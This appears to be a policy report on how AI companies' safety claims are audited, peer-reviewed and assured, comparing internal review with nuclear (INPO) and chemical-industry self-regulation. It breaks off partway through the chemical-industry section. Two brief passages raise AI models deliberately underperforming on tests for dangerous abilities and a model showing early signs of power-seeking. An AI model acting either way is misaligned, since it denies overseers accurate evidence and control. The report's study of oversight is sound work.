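# Peer review and independent verification of responsible AI practice in private companies

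## Audits, peer review and assurance: what is checked and by whom

Companies that build artificial intelligence, or use it to sort job applicants or answer customers, publish principles, policies and test results that make claims about how safely and fairly they do so. A *frontier developer* (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) usually publishes a *safety framework*, its policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It also tends to release a *system card* with each new model, in which its staff describe the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Customers, insurers, investors and governments act on these statements, but hardly any of them can find out whether a given statement is true.

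In independent verification, someone outside a company examines its practices. The examiner may be an auditor, a government inspector or, in *peer review*, staff from other companies in the same industry or from a body those companies run. Such checks are routine in accounting, aviation and food but new in AI, where even people who support them disagree about who should carry them out.

### Why outsiders cannot check for themselves

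Commercial secrecy and security are both obstacles to full public disclosure. Companies keep the inner workings of a model, the data behind it and the minutes of the meeting that approved its release private because they would help a rival. In their proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that developers already withhold details of how their models might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, because the same details would help the weapon-maker. The public therefore has good reason not to want full disclosure.

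Even if companies disclosed everything, most readers would lack the expertise to assess the evidence. A table of test scores means little to someone who does not know how the tests were run, whether the results carry over to ordinary use, or whether the company left out a bad score. Brundage and colleagues find that public documents rarely settle these points, and they expect public information to become even less adequate. Developers may use some models only inside the company, or give selected customers versions with fewer safeguards, and testing the public product reveals nothing about either. More capable models may also deliberately perform badly on tests for dangerous abilities.

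Other industries get around the problem by letting an outsider examine the secret material under a promise of confidentiality and publish a conclusion about it. Companies already do this with financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, the specialists they hire to break into their own computer systems. The arrangement still requires trust, but in the examiner rather than the company, and much of the argument about AI auditing is about whether the examiner would deserve it.

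### The parts of an examination

Accountants have worked out in detail what an examination consists of. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) set rules for examining anything other than past financial results in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). In plain terms, such an examination involves a claim, a criterion, evidence, an examiner, a conclusion and an audience.

Suppose a company announces that its assistant gives dangerous instructions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations. This statement is the *claim*, and the company (the *auditee*, once an audit starts) is responsible for it. The company has not specified which version of the assistant its staff tested, whether the safety filters were on, or whether the test conversations imitated ordinary customers or people trying hard to extract a recipe for a nerve agent. The same assistant could easily stay below the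 claimed rate in tests that imitate ordinary customers and exceed it in the others.

The *criterion* is the rule, standard or promise against which the examiner judges. Here it has to include the threshold of 1 in 1,000 and a written definition of "dangerous instructions" that makes clear whether half a recipe counts, or a recipe that any library holds. The definition must be settled early, because it is too easy to decide afterwards that the worrying answers were not really dangerous. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, urges evaluators to define the result that would worry them before they run the test.

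The *evidence* might be the transcripts, the grade that staff gave each one, and records of how they chose the conversations. The IAASB distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality. A hundred transcripts hand-picked by the company would fail on both, because that is too few to expose such a rare fault and the company has the most to gain from the result. The examiner's view also depends on access to the model. *Black-box* access means seeing only its outputs, *grey-box* access adds some internal information, and *white-box* access includes everything.

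In what accountants call an attestation engagement, the company has already measured the rate and the examiner checks its work. In a direct engagement, the examiner conducts and grades the conversations itself. This relies less on the company's choice of tests, but it takes more time and usually requires more access.

The examiner then gives a *conclusion* in a written report. The examiner may find the figure right or wrong, or may be unable to tell. If the examiner can't tell and a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the readers, the IAASB requires the examiner to decline to give a conclusion, or to withdraw where the law allows it. The IAASB's definition of a misstatement also covers omissions, so a company that ran the test five times and published only the best run would probably have misstated its result, even though the published number came from a real test.

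The last element is the *audience*, which the accountants define as people other than the party responsible for the claim, such as a hospital choosing an AI assistant, an insurer setting a premium or a regulator. A report that only the company's managers read may well improve the product, but it gives outsiders no reason for confidence.

### Verification, evaluation, audit and assurance

To *verify* a claim is to check whether it is true, while to *evaluate*, in the sense used here for oversight, is to judge whether the practice behind the claim is good enough. AI researchers also use "evaluation" for any test of what a model can do, and the two uses are often confused. The company in the example could pass verification and fail evaluation. If its assistant holds a million conversations a day, and if real users resemble the test ones, a true claim of "fewer than 1 in 1,000" still allows for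 nearly a thousand dangerous answers daily.

Companies can also pass verification more easily by claiming little. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer whose only statement is that it thought about safety before release. An auditor could easily confirm this without making anyone safer, so they want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims. Claims about intended future use raise a different problem, because an examiner can confirm only that they are plausible. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard vocabulary for this kind of work, calls this "validation" and reserves "verification" for events that have happened and results that exist.

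An *audit* is a structured examination of claims or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. *Assurance* is the justified confidence an audit gives its audience about something they cannot check themselves. *Certification* is a formal statement that a company meets a standard, and *accreditation* is a formal statement that the certifier is competent to certify.

Outside these definitions, usage is inconsistent. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025) treats an audit as one kind of assurance engagement, ordinarily an examination of financial statements. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an audit as a search for fault in a system's outcomes after release. In that paper, assurance also covers the process that produced those outcomes, runs throughout development and aims at improvement. Bogen complains that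 people use audit, evaluation, red-teaming and assurance interchangeably. This matters in practice because an order for *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system to make it misbehave, could result in either of two kinds of work. A red team that hunts for unforeseen harms needs many kinds of people who are free to choose their approach, whereas one that tests a particular safeguard may need a few specialists and a fixed protocol.

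### First, second and third parties

The standard way to classify reviewers is by their relationship to the company under review. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a first-party review is one that the company carries out on itself. A review by a hired consultant is still first-party if the company controls the consultant's work. A second-party review comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that tests an assistant before buying it. A third-party reviewer is independent of the company and has no user's interest in the product.

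Sources define these labels differently. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators among second parties because they represent users, whereas ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. Kim and colleagues call an assessment third-party if the assessors are outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this definition would include assessments by employees of the same company who work on another team.

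Money is a bigger gap, because an auditor paid by the company it audits can meet the ISO/IEC definition of independence and still have a strong reason to please that company. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. Bogen offers a test that is probably better than the label "independent", which is to ask who decides which systems the examiner sees, which questions the examiner may ask, and whether the findings are made public.

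Peer review is hard to classify. When engineers from one AI developer examine a competitor's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with each other's models, the reviewers are outside the competitor's control and understand the technology better than almost anyone. But they might gain from embarrassing a rival, or they might go easy on it because their own model will be reviewed next.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

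No examination can make a claim certain, so accountants grade assurance by the risk that the examiner approves a materially wrong statement. For *reasonable assurance*, the examiner works until that risk is acceptably low and then gives a positive opinion. For *limited assurance*, the examiner does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), a manual for examining companies' sustainability reports, uses the phrase "nothing has come to the practitioner's attention".

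For the assistant, a reasonable assurance conclusion would read roughly "in our opinion the company has stated the rate correctly under its definition of dangerous". A limited assurance conclusion would read "we saw nothing that makes us think the rate is wrong", which an examiner could truthfully sign after barely looking. To prevent this, the IAASB requires enough work to raise readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential", which is still a low minimum. The standard sets no minimum list of procedures beyond its general requirements, and limited assurance covers everything from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. Two reports with the same wording can therefore rest on very different amounts of work.

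Limited and reasonable assurance also differ in procedure. An examiner giving limited assurance carries out the planned checks and may stop if they reveal nothing suspicious. Otherwise, the examiner must investigate further until they can conclude that the statement is probably sound or that it is wrong. Reasonable assurance starts with a closer study of where errors are likely, and the examiner may have to revise that study and extend the checks in light of new evidence. It still doesn't provide certainty, because examiners test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

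An ordinary audit of company accounts gives reasonable assurance. The IAASB warns that investors, who are used to this level, may also expect it of sustainability reports, although most jurisdictions that require assurance of those reports are starting with only limited assurance. Readers of AI audits could likewise assume more assurance than the audits provide. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, partly so that auditors would state in each report how much confidence it supports.

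### From the 2020 report to the proposals of 2026

The present debate takes much of its framing from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop. More than 80 AI organisations had by then announced ethical principles. The report argued that such principles are not binding and that outsiders had no good way to tell whether a developer was following them. It compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, norms and institutions and pay little attention to manufacturers' safety publicity.

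Their remedy was the *verifiable claim*, a falsifiable statement that people can test against evidence and argument to judge how likely it is to be true. The 1-in-1,000 figure qualifies once somebody has defined its terms, unlike "We take safety seriously." They made ten recommendations on institutions, software and hardware. The first was a modest proposal for a coalition to set up a task force to study how to conduct and fund third-party audits. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that checking claims would not by itself make development responsible.

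By 2024 the debate had shifted to whether evaluations should be mandatory. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had asked for public comments on AI accountability, and its *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) records disagreement within the industry. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release, while OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on testing. The agency wanted both internal and independent evaluations, and thought legal requirements might be necessary.

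Proposals for outside audits of AI companies multiplied in 2026. Early in the year, Brundage and colleagues conceded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. In June, two California lawmakers, Jerry McNerney and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed to align their bills on standards for independent assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, criticizes a blueprint for federal rules, hosted by OpenAI, that includes third-party audits. It argues that the blueprint reads like a list of obligations when it is really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. By August, both state and federal lawmakers were promoting outside auditors, according to Whitford's *Auditing pitch sparks US debate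 about how to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists very different plans for assessment: audits of particular uses, private *independent verification organisations* that would certify models, a single testing body, government approval before release, and assessors who work inside AI companies. Bogen and co-authors warn that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

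### Who should check?

Four answers run through all of this.

- The company can check itself, through internal reviewers who answer to the board and not to the managers they review.
- Other companies in the industry can check it, since they know the technology and suffer too when one of them causes a disaster.
- Independent auditors and certifiers can check it, reading confidential evidence and publishing what they conclude.
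- The state can check it, with legal power to demand evidence and to punish false statements.

Checking by the company or its industry, under rules they set for themselves, goes by the name of *self-regulation*. Serious proposals often combine the answers. Brundage and colleagues, for example, want private auditors under public supervision, partly because they doubt that most governments can hire enough experts. Which mixture looks sensible depends on five questions:

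1. Do companies keep safety promises that nobody enforces? The case for leaving them to check themselves rests heavily on this.
2. What do outsiders find when they look? If they only confirm what the company already knew, their access is hard to justify.
3. Who pays the examiner? Some US proposals copy FINRA, the body that brokerage firms fund to police their own trade, and CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats that funding as an immediate concern for independence.
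4. How much access does a reliable conclusion need, and can the company refuse it? CFR lists guaranteed access among the points that the proposals leave undefined.
5. Does the company behave differently afterwards? An accurate report can still sit in a drawer.

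## Review inside the company

The main argument for letting an AI company check itself is that its staff can inspect the training data and the unfinished versions of a model, and can question the people who built it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020), eight of whose nine authors worked at Google, points out that outsiders usually see only a model's outputs.

Staff inside a company can test versions of a product that the public never sees, as Microsoft did with MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in autumn 2025. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), staff first tested the model with every external safety filter switched off and found that it would draw some harmful images on request. They then turned the filters on, tested the model again with their own set of hostile prompts, and added detectors for what got through. In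 a final check on child safety, they found that the model sometimes drew children when the prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter stricter, accepting that it would also block some harmless images.

Insiders can also act before a product harms anyone. Raji and colleagues note that outside audits tend to come after release, whereas an internal team can have a product redesigned or advise the company to drop it. Knowing the products also helps insiders work quickly. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, about seven a day. That pace would be hard for an outsider who had to learn each product from scratch.

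Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks also mostly miss the period when a developer uses a new model only internally. Schuett (2023) writes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that outside auditors may lack context, typically see a company at one point in time, and may not get sensitive material such as current research. Schuett still wants outside audits to complement internal ones.

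### From intake to release

Copilot Health is a part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant where people can combine health questions with their medical records and data from wearable devices. Microsoft's process for releasing it is an example of how review works in a large company.

A product team at Microsoft starts by answering a few factual questions about what it is building. Software uses the answers to assign a risk level and matching requirements. People with no training in risk can therefore start the process, but a team that describes its product too favorably could be given too few requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to the way risk levels and requirements are assigned.

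Some products go on to a closer examination called a Sensitive Uses review. Microsoft requires one if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company's Office of Responsible AI, a central team of specialists, handled more than 450 such cases in the year to June 2026. Microsoft also keeps a list of restricted uses, for which it limits development or deployment, according to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

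Copilot Health went through a Sensitive Uses review, and the team documented two main risks. The assistant might rely on poor sources, such as a stranger's blog. It might also answer before it has enough information. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, which could change the answer.

The team then ran automated tests that clinicians had helped to design, and more than 250 licensed clinicians, along with members of the public, judged the product. Other testers tried to provoke failures. The designers made the assistant ask follow-up questions and show material from Harvard Health for over 500 common conditions and treatments. In May 2026 Microsoft released it to a selected group of American adults so that staff could watch how people used it before releasing it more widely.

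The Microsoft case study does not give the clinicians' scores or the score that would have stopped the launch, so a reader can see that the product was tested a lot but not how close it came to failing. Following Bogen's advice to define a worrying result before running the test would have helped.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence of policies, testing, repairs, launch review and monitoring. A forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves model releases, and products built on those models go through separate expert reviews. One of Google's internal teams that test systems by attacking them completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. For its Gemini 3 model, Google also published its reasons for judging the release safe, gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from several outside firms.

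Both companies have bodies above the reviewers. At Microsoft, a Responsible AI Council of corporate vice-presidents holds quarterly oversight meetings, and the company's responsible AI leaders regularly brief a board committee. Google has an AGI Futures Council, named after artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental tasks). Its members are senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and they make recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities.

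It is harder to find out how often internal review leads to a refusal. Microsoft publishes the number of reviews but not the number of refusals. The company has given at least one example, reported in Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. A California police department wanted real-time facial recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras, and Microsoft turned the request down as "premature". So by Microsoft's own account, internal review can block a sale. However, refusing one customer's request is much easier than stopping a flagship model that already has a launch date.

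Review continues after release. In 2025 Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 reports of possible problems and opened full AI safety or security cases on more than 600. In one incident, outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard activity log. To investigate, Microsoft searched over 90 million entries in a second set of records that only insiders had. It found no evidence that anyone had suffered harm, and it fixed the fault.

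### SMACTR, a procedure from 2020

Raji and colleagues had already described a more demanding procedure for internal review, called SMACTR (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection). They illustrated it with an invented consulting firm that has five AI principles, including privacy and non-discrimination, and two clients. One client wants software to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

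During *scoping*, the auditors read the product team's proposal, look for similar systems elsewhere, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which describe whom the system could affect and how badly. They hardly work with the software at this stage.

In *mapping*, the auditors work out who built which part and interview those people. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could go wrong. A false alarm from the child abuse screening tool might break up a family, and a missed case might leave a child injured or dead. The photo booth could pose less obvious risks to autistic customers, or to people from cultures with different habits of smiling.

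*Artifact collection* means gathering the records that the developers should have kept. These include a model card, which summarises what a model is for and how well it works for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes the training data. Auditors can make the team write any missing records. The booth's datasheet shows that nearly 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

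In the *testing* stage, the auditors then try to make the system fail in the ways they have listed, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In *reflection*, they compare the results with the company's principles, agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers and write a report. The imaginary firm might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave it off until the customer turns it on. It might cancel the child abuse tool.

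Both clients are invented, so they illustrate the procedure but don't test it. Raji and colleagues also did not settle some hard questions, including how to choose which systems to audit and how large a gap in accuracy between groups is too large. But parts of the procedure are now ordinary practice. Google and Microsoft both publish model cards, and Microsoft's teams identify, measure and reduce risks in much the same order as in the procedure.

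SMACTR's auditors are employees who present their findings to the company's leaders and the product team. Later work has focused on whether the auditors should report to someone else.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk according to the *three lines model*, whose best-known version comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The managers who build and sell a product are responsible for controlling its risks. Specialists in areas such as risk, law and compliance advise those managers and challenge their decisions. Internal audit checks the work of both groups and reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

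The board needs internal audit because most of its members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. Schuett (2023) explains in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer. In an AI company, internal auditors could ask why staff tested for some dangerous abilities and not others. They could also sit in on meetings to see whether the company follows its safety framework or only completes the paperwork.

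At Microsoft, product teams hold the first of these roles and the Office of Responsible AI appears to hold much of the second. Microsoft describes no step in its chain of oversight where internal audit checks the reviews.

The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, which Schuett cites, 75% said their organisation followed it, although the survey left out anyone who had not heard of it. Schuett looked for good studies of whether the model reduces risk, makes boards better informed or improves compliance with risk rules, and found none. Companies cannot easily run randomised trials on their own structure, and they apply the model so differently that they are hard to compare.

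Schuett describes a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany that compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and passing an audit may make managers feel safer even if the risk has not fallen. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better detection of fraud. These are useful, but judging whether a model could help to make a weapon is a different task.

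Critics say that the managers responsible for a risk often earn more by taking it, and that the specialists who should challenge them see only what those managers choose to show. Several layers of checking may also create a false sense of security, since each group can assume that another will catch the problem. Schuett thinks these are reasons to apply the model carefully rather than abandon it, and concedes that the argument for using it in AI is mostly theoretical.

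Frontier developers have been slow to adopt internal audit. Large technology companies had internal audit teams when Schuett wrote, but these paid little attention to the harm AI might do to society, and smaller laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to have such teams at all. By December 2025 developers were commissioning outside tests of particular dangers and obtaining security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was checking company governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must now make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose whether that person works in internal audit.

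Gomez and colleagues also describe how such a team would operate. Its head would draw up a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it. Auditing the models shows dangerous abilities most directly, but the results go out of date quickly and the work can delay a release. Auditing the systems around a model, such as monitoring and protection against theft, shows whether safeguards work from day to day. Auditing governance, including who can override a decision to hold back a release, costs least, and its results stay valid longest.

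A yearly audit could miss three major model releases, since by one estimate they occur roughly every 110 days. One proposal is to check different things at different intervals. Another option is for an internal head of audit to bring in outside specialists, which would add independence while letting the company limit who sees its most sensitive information.

### Ethics review boards

An ethics review board examines proposed AI systems and advises on them or votes on whether they go ahead. Raji and colleagues made such a board part of their scoping stage and wanted its members to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, who might notice assumptions that the developers share.

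Google tried a board made up entirely of outsiders in 2019. On 26 March it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members included academics, a former senior US diplomat and the head of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. On 4 April, Google told the news site Vox that it was ending the council.

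The council's collapse is better evidence of how much such a board depends on its host company than of whether outside advisers improve decisions, because the council never reviewed a product. Google picked the members, decided what they would discuss and closed the council as soon as it became a problem.

Boards made up largely of employees last longer, although few outsiders see them at work. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight of whom described a board at their organisation. Four of the boards were in health, two in finance, one in government and one in technology.

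The review boards' membership varied widely. One health board drew on experts in ethics, privacy, law and clinical work, while another consisted of clinicians. In finance, the members were officers already responsible for controlling the risk of faulty models, and they examined every model, with closer scrutiny of the riskier ones. The technology board required at least one technical member and one who studied how technology affects society, and it reviewed only documents.

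Five of the eight boards could decide whether a system went ahead, by a vote, by consensus or through their chairs. The other three (the government board, the technology board and one of the health boards) could not. A board without this power can still be useful, but only while managers are willing to listen to it.

Staff volunteered for five of the boards, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from colleagues who had another job. Half the boards had no settled way to measure their success. One of the finance boards counted a lack of public failures as success, though that could also be due to luck.

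Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance, and that support from senior leaders is one of the things boards need most. The researchers identify money as the greatest obstacle, because careful review can conflict with profit. They based their findings on the opinions of a few people they selected for their experience, so the study is a better guide to how boards operate than to whether they prevent harm. Only one of the eight boards was in technology, so the study offers little evidence about frontier developers. The researchers do note that several large technology companies announced responsible AI teams with great publicity and later dismantled them.

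### When reviewers answer to the people they review

Internal review works only if employees are willing to give bad news to people who control their careers. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and warn that audits could become a way to manage its reputation.

The pressure on internal review is greatest when the stakes are highest. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind safety frameworks that Schuett examined included commitments to pause development or release if safeguards were not good enough for a model's abilities. A pause would be very expensive, so everyone involved has a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are adequate. Staff can reach that conclusion without lying, by interpreting a worrying test result generously or by never running the test that might produce one.

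A company's organisation chart may not show whether its internal review is independent. Kevin Scott, one of the two leaders of Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, is also the company's chief technology officer and executive vice-president of AI. Someone in that position, unlike a junior reviewer, has the authority to stop a product, but also has a direct interest in shipping it.

Supporters of internal audit want the reviewers to report to the board, which can overrule managers and even replace the chief executive. This is probably the best arrangement available inside a company, but Schuett notes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI well enough to do the job.

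A board may also struggle to act on what it learns. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to press reports, some of them believed he had withheld information from them. After staff and the public protested, Altman returned and directors resigned. Schuett uses the episode to show how much a board needs its own source of information, but admits that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed the outcome. The episode also suggests that a board's power to remove a chief executive may be weaker in practice than its formal authority implies.

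Internal audit could also give whistleblowers a way around their managers. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs of power-seeking behavior in a model, and a research lead who threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Internal auditors could hear the complaint, take it to the board and advise the engineer on self-protection. The engineer would then not have to publish details that might be dangerous. This is an unusual job for internal auditors, and it would work only if staff believed that the auditors were independent of management. Microsoft says that it updated its whistleblower policy over the past year to cover concerns about AI, but companies can later change such policies.

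An internal auditor reports to the company's directors, even if no manager can influence the audit, so customers and governments normally see only what the company decides to publish. This is one reason Schuett argues that AI developers should not "grade their own homework" and will eventually need regulation.

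## Review by other companies in the industry

Reviewers from other companies escape some of this pressure, because the managers they examine do not control their careers. They also understand the technology, and governments find it hard to hire people who do. The US Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster, wrote in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that regulators would probably never match the oil industry's expertise, partly because they could not match its salaries.

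Companies also have a selfish reason to check each other. An accident at one nuclear plant can turn the public against all of them, as happened in Germany after the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," the chairman of an American utility said in 2010, according to Claims Journal. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw on nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry bodies could do important safety work in AI too.

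### How INPO examines a nuclear plant

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its 22 members include every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Their dues pay for most of its budget of about $110 million, and some of their chief executives sit on its board. These figures come from INPO's own account of its work, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, published in 2026.

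INPO has about 375 staff. Roughly a third of its technical staff are experts on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months at a time. Utilities also expected to lend about 650 employees for shorter assignments in 2025. The Oil Spill Commission found that INPO pays its permanent staff about what the industry would, and that visiting peers never inspect their own employer's plants.

A team visits each plant about every two years. Every second visit is a full peer review under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart, and has traditionally involved 18 to 25 people. For the visit in between, INPO starts with a core team of four and adjusts the team's size based on the plant's record.

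In 2011, the Oil Spill Commission described a full INPO inspection as taking five or six weeks. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week writing up its findings, with perhaps another week going over them with INPO's president. INPO later tried a three-week version of the mid-cycle visit at the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota. According to USA Communications' *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019), the team spent a week at the plant and a week in Atlanta starting its report, and then a smaller group returned to the plant to check the findings.

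Inspectors spend much of their time on site watching people do their jobs. They put control-room crews through simulated emergencies and, where they can, observe refuelling, start-ups and fire drills. They look at maintenance, chemistry, radiation protection and training. They also look for faults that no single department is responsible for, such as a failure to learn from accidents elsewhere. They judge the plant against what INPO calls standards of excellence, which often go beyond what the law requires.

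The team then gives the plant a score from 1 (the best) to 5 and presents the results to the utility's chief executive. The plant has to fix the weaknesses on the team's list, and INPO checks that it has done so.

Much of the pressure to score well comes from an annual conference. In the Oil Spill Commission's account, INPO's president takes the utilities' chief executives into a private room and shows them the score of every plant. Anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain why immediately. At dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, and a former head of nuclear operations compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award. In 2011 about 40% of plants had a 1, another 40–50% had a 2, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. A score of 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

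INPO also monitors plants between visits. Utilities send it operating data every month and must report the most urgent events within six working days. INPO removes the plant's name from useful lessons and shares them with other plants. Its most serious reports include recommendations that every member has to act on.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, receives INPO's evaluation reports and charges less to insure plants with good scores. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had found equally good oversight, and by 2011 none had tried.

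INPO can suspend a member that ignores it, but it probably gets more leverage from the NRC. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it lets the utility report the violation first, and makes sure the NRC finds out if the utility doesn't. Starting in 1984, INPO's inspectors found serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The utility did too little to fix them, even as INPO kept pressing, and the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the utility's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

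INPO keeps its reports and scores confidential because it believes that plant staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly. Its inspections therefore give assurance to other utilities, the insurer and, to some extent, the NRC, but the public sees almost none of the results, and someone who lives next to a plant cannot look up its score.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island. By 2010 they had run more than 90% of the time for three years, according to Claims Journal. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the country has not had another major nuclear accident. NRC chair Ho Nieh credits INPO with much of this and calls its inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

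It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper on the chemical industry, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly all companies tend to join such a scheme at the same time. This leaves researchers without non-members to compare them with. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island had also called for strict new government standards, so plants had more than one reason to change.

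Utilities would have wanted more reliable plants in any case. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Camacho mentions 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is useful evidence about reliability, but less useful about meltdowns, which are so rare that even four decades without one do little to show that INPO prevents them.

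INPO's own statements are also hard to check. In a document dated January 2025, it wrote that its goal of halving the number of events that could lead to something worse was "proving to be challenging". A year later, in the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place said the industry had beaten its annual target every year. Both statements could be true if the annual targets were modest, but an outsider cannot easily tell. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has at times criticised INPO for inspecting some plants without enough rigour, and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

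Many companies that now want to build reactors have never run one, which is a new challenge for INPO. Camacho found that Natura Resources was the only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors that had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully, since nobody yet knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Place told Gallier that newcomers also worry about their intellectual property, and INPO is drafting non-disclosure agreements with some of them.

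INPO was in talks with many other reactor companies, and most of the newcomers are years from producing electricity, so they may still join. But the NRC plans fewer inspections at power plants, and Nieh has defended this partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the newcomers stay out, the government will have cut its own checks partly because of a system that does not cover them.

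### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a much gentler form of self-regulation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 by requiring its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

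Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets. For example, a company had to show "ongoing reduction" of waste, which it could in theory do by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for poor performance when King and Lenox (2000) examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

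King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with non-members, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Membership among these companies rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 by 1996.

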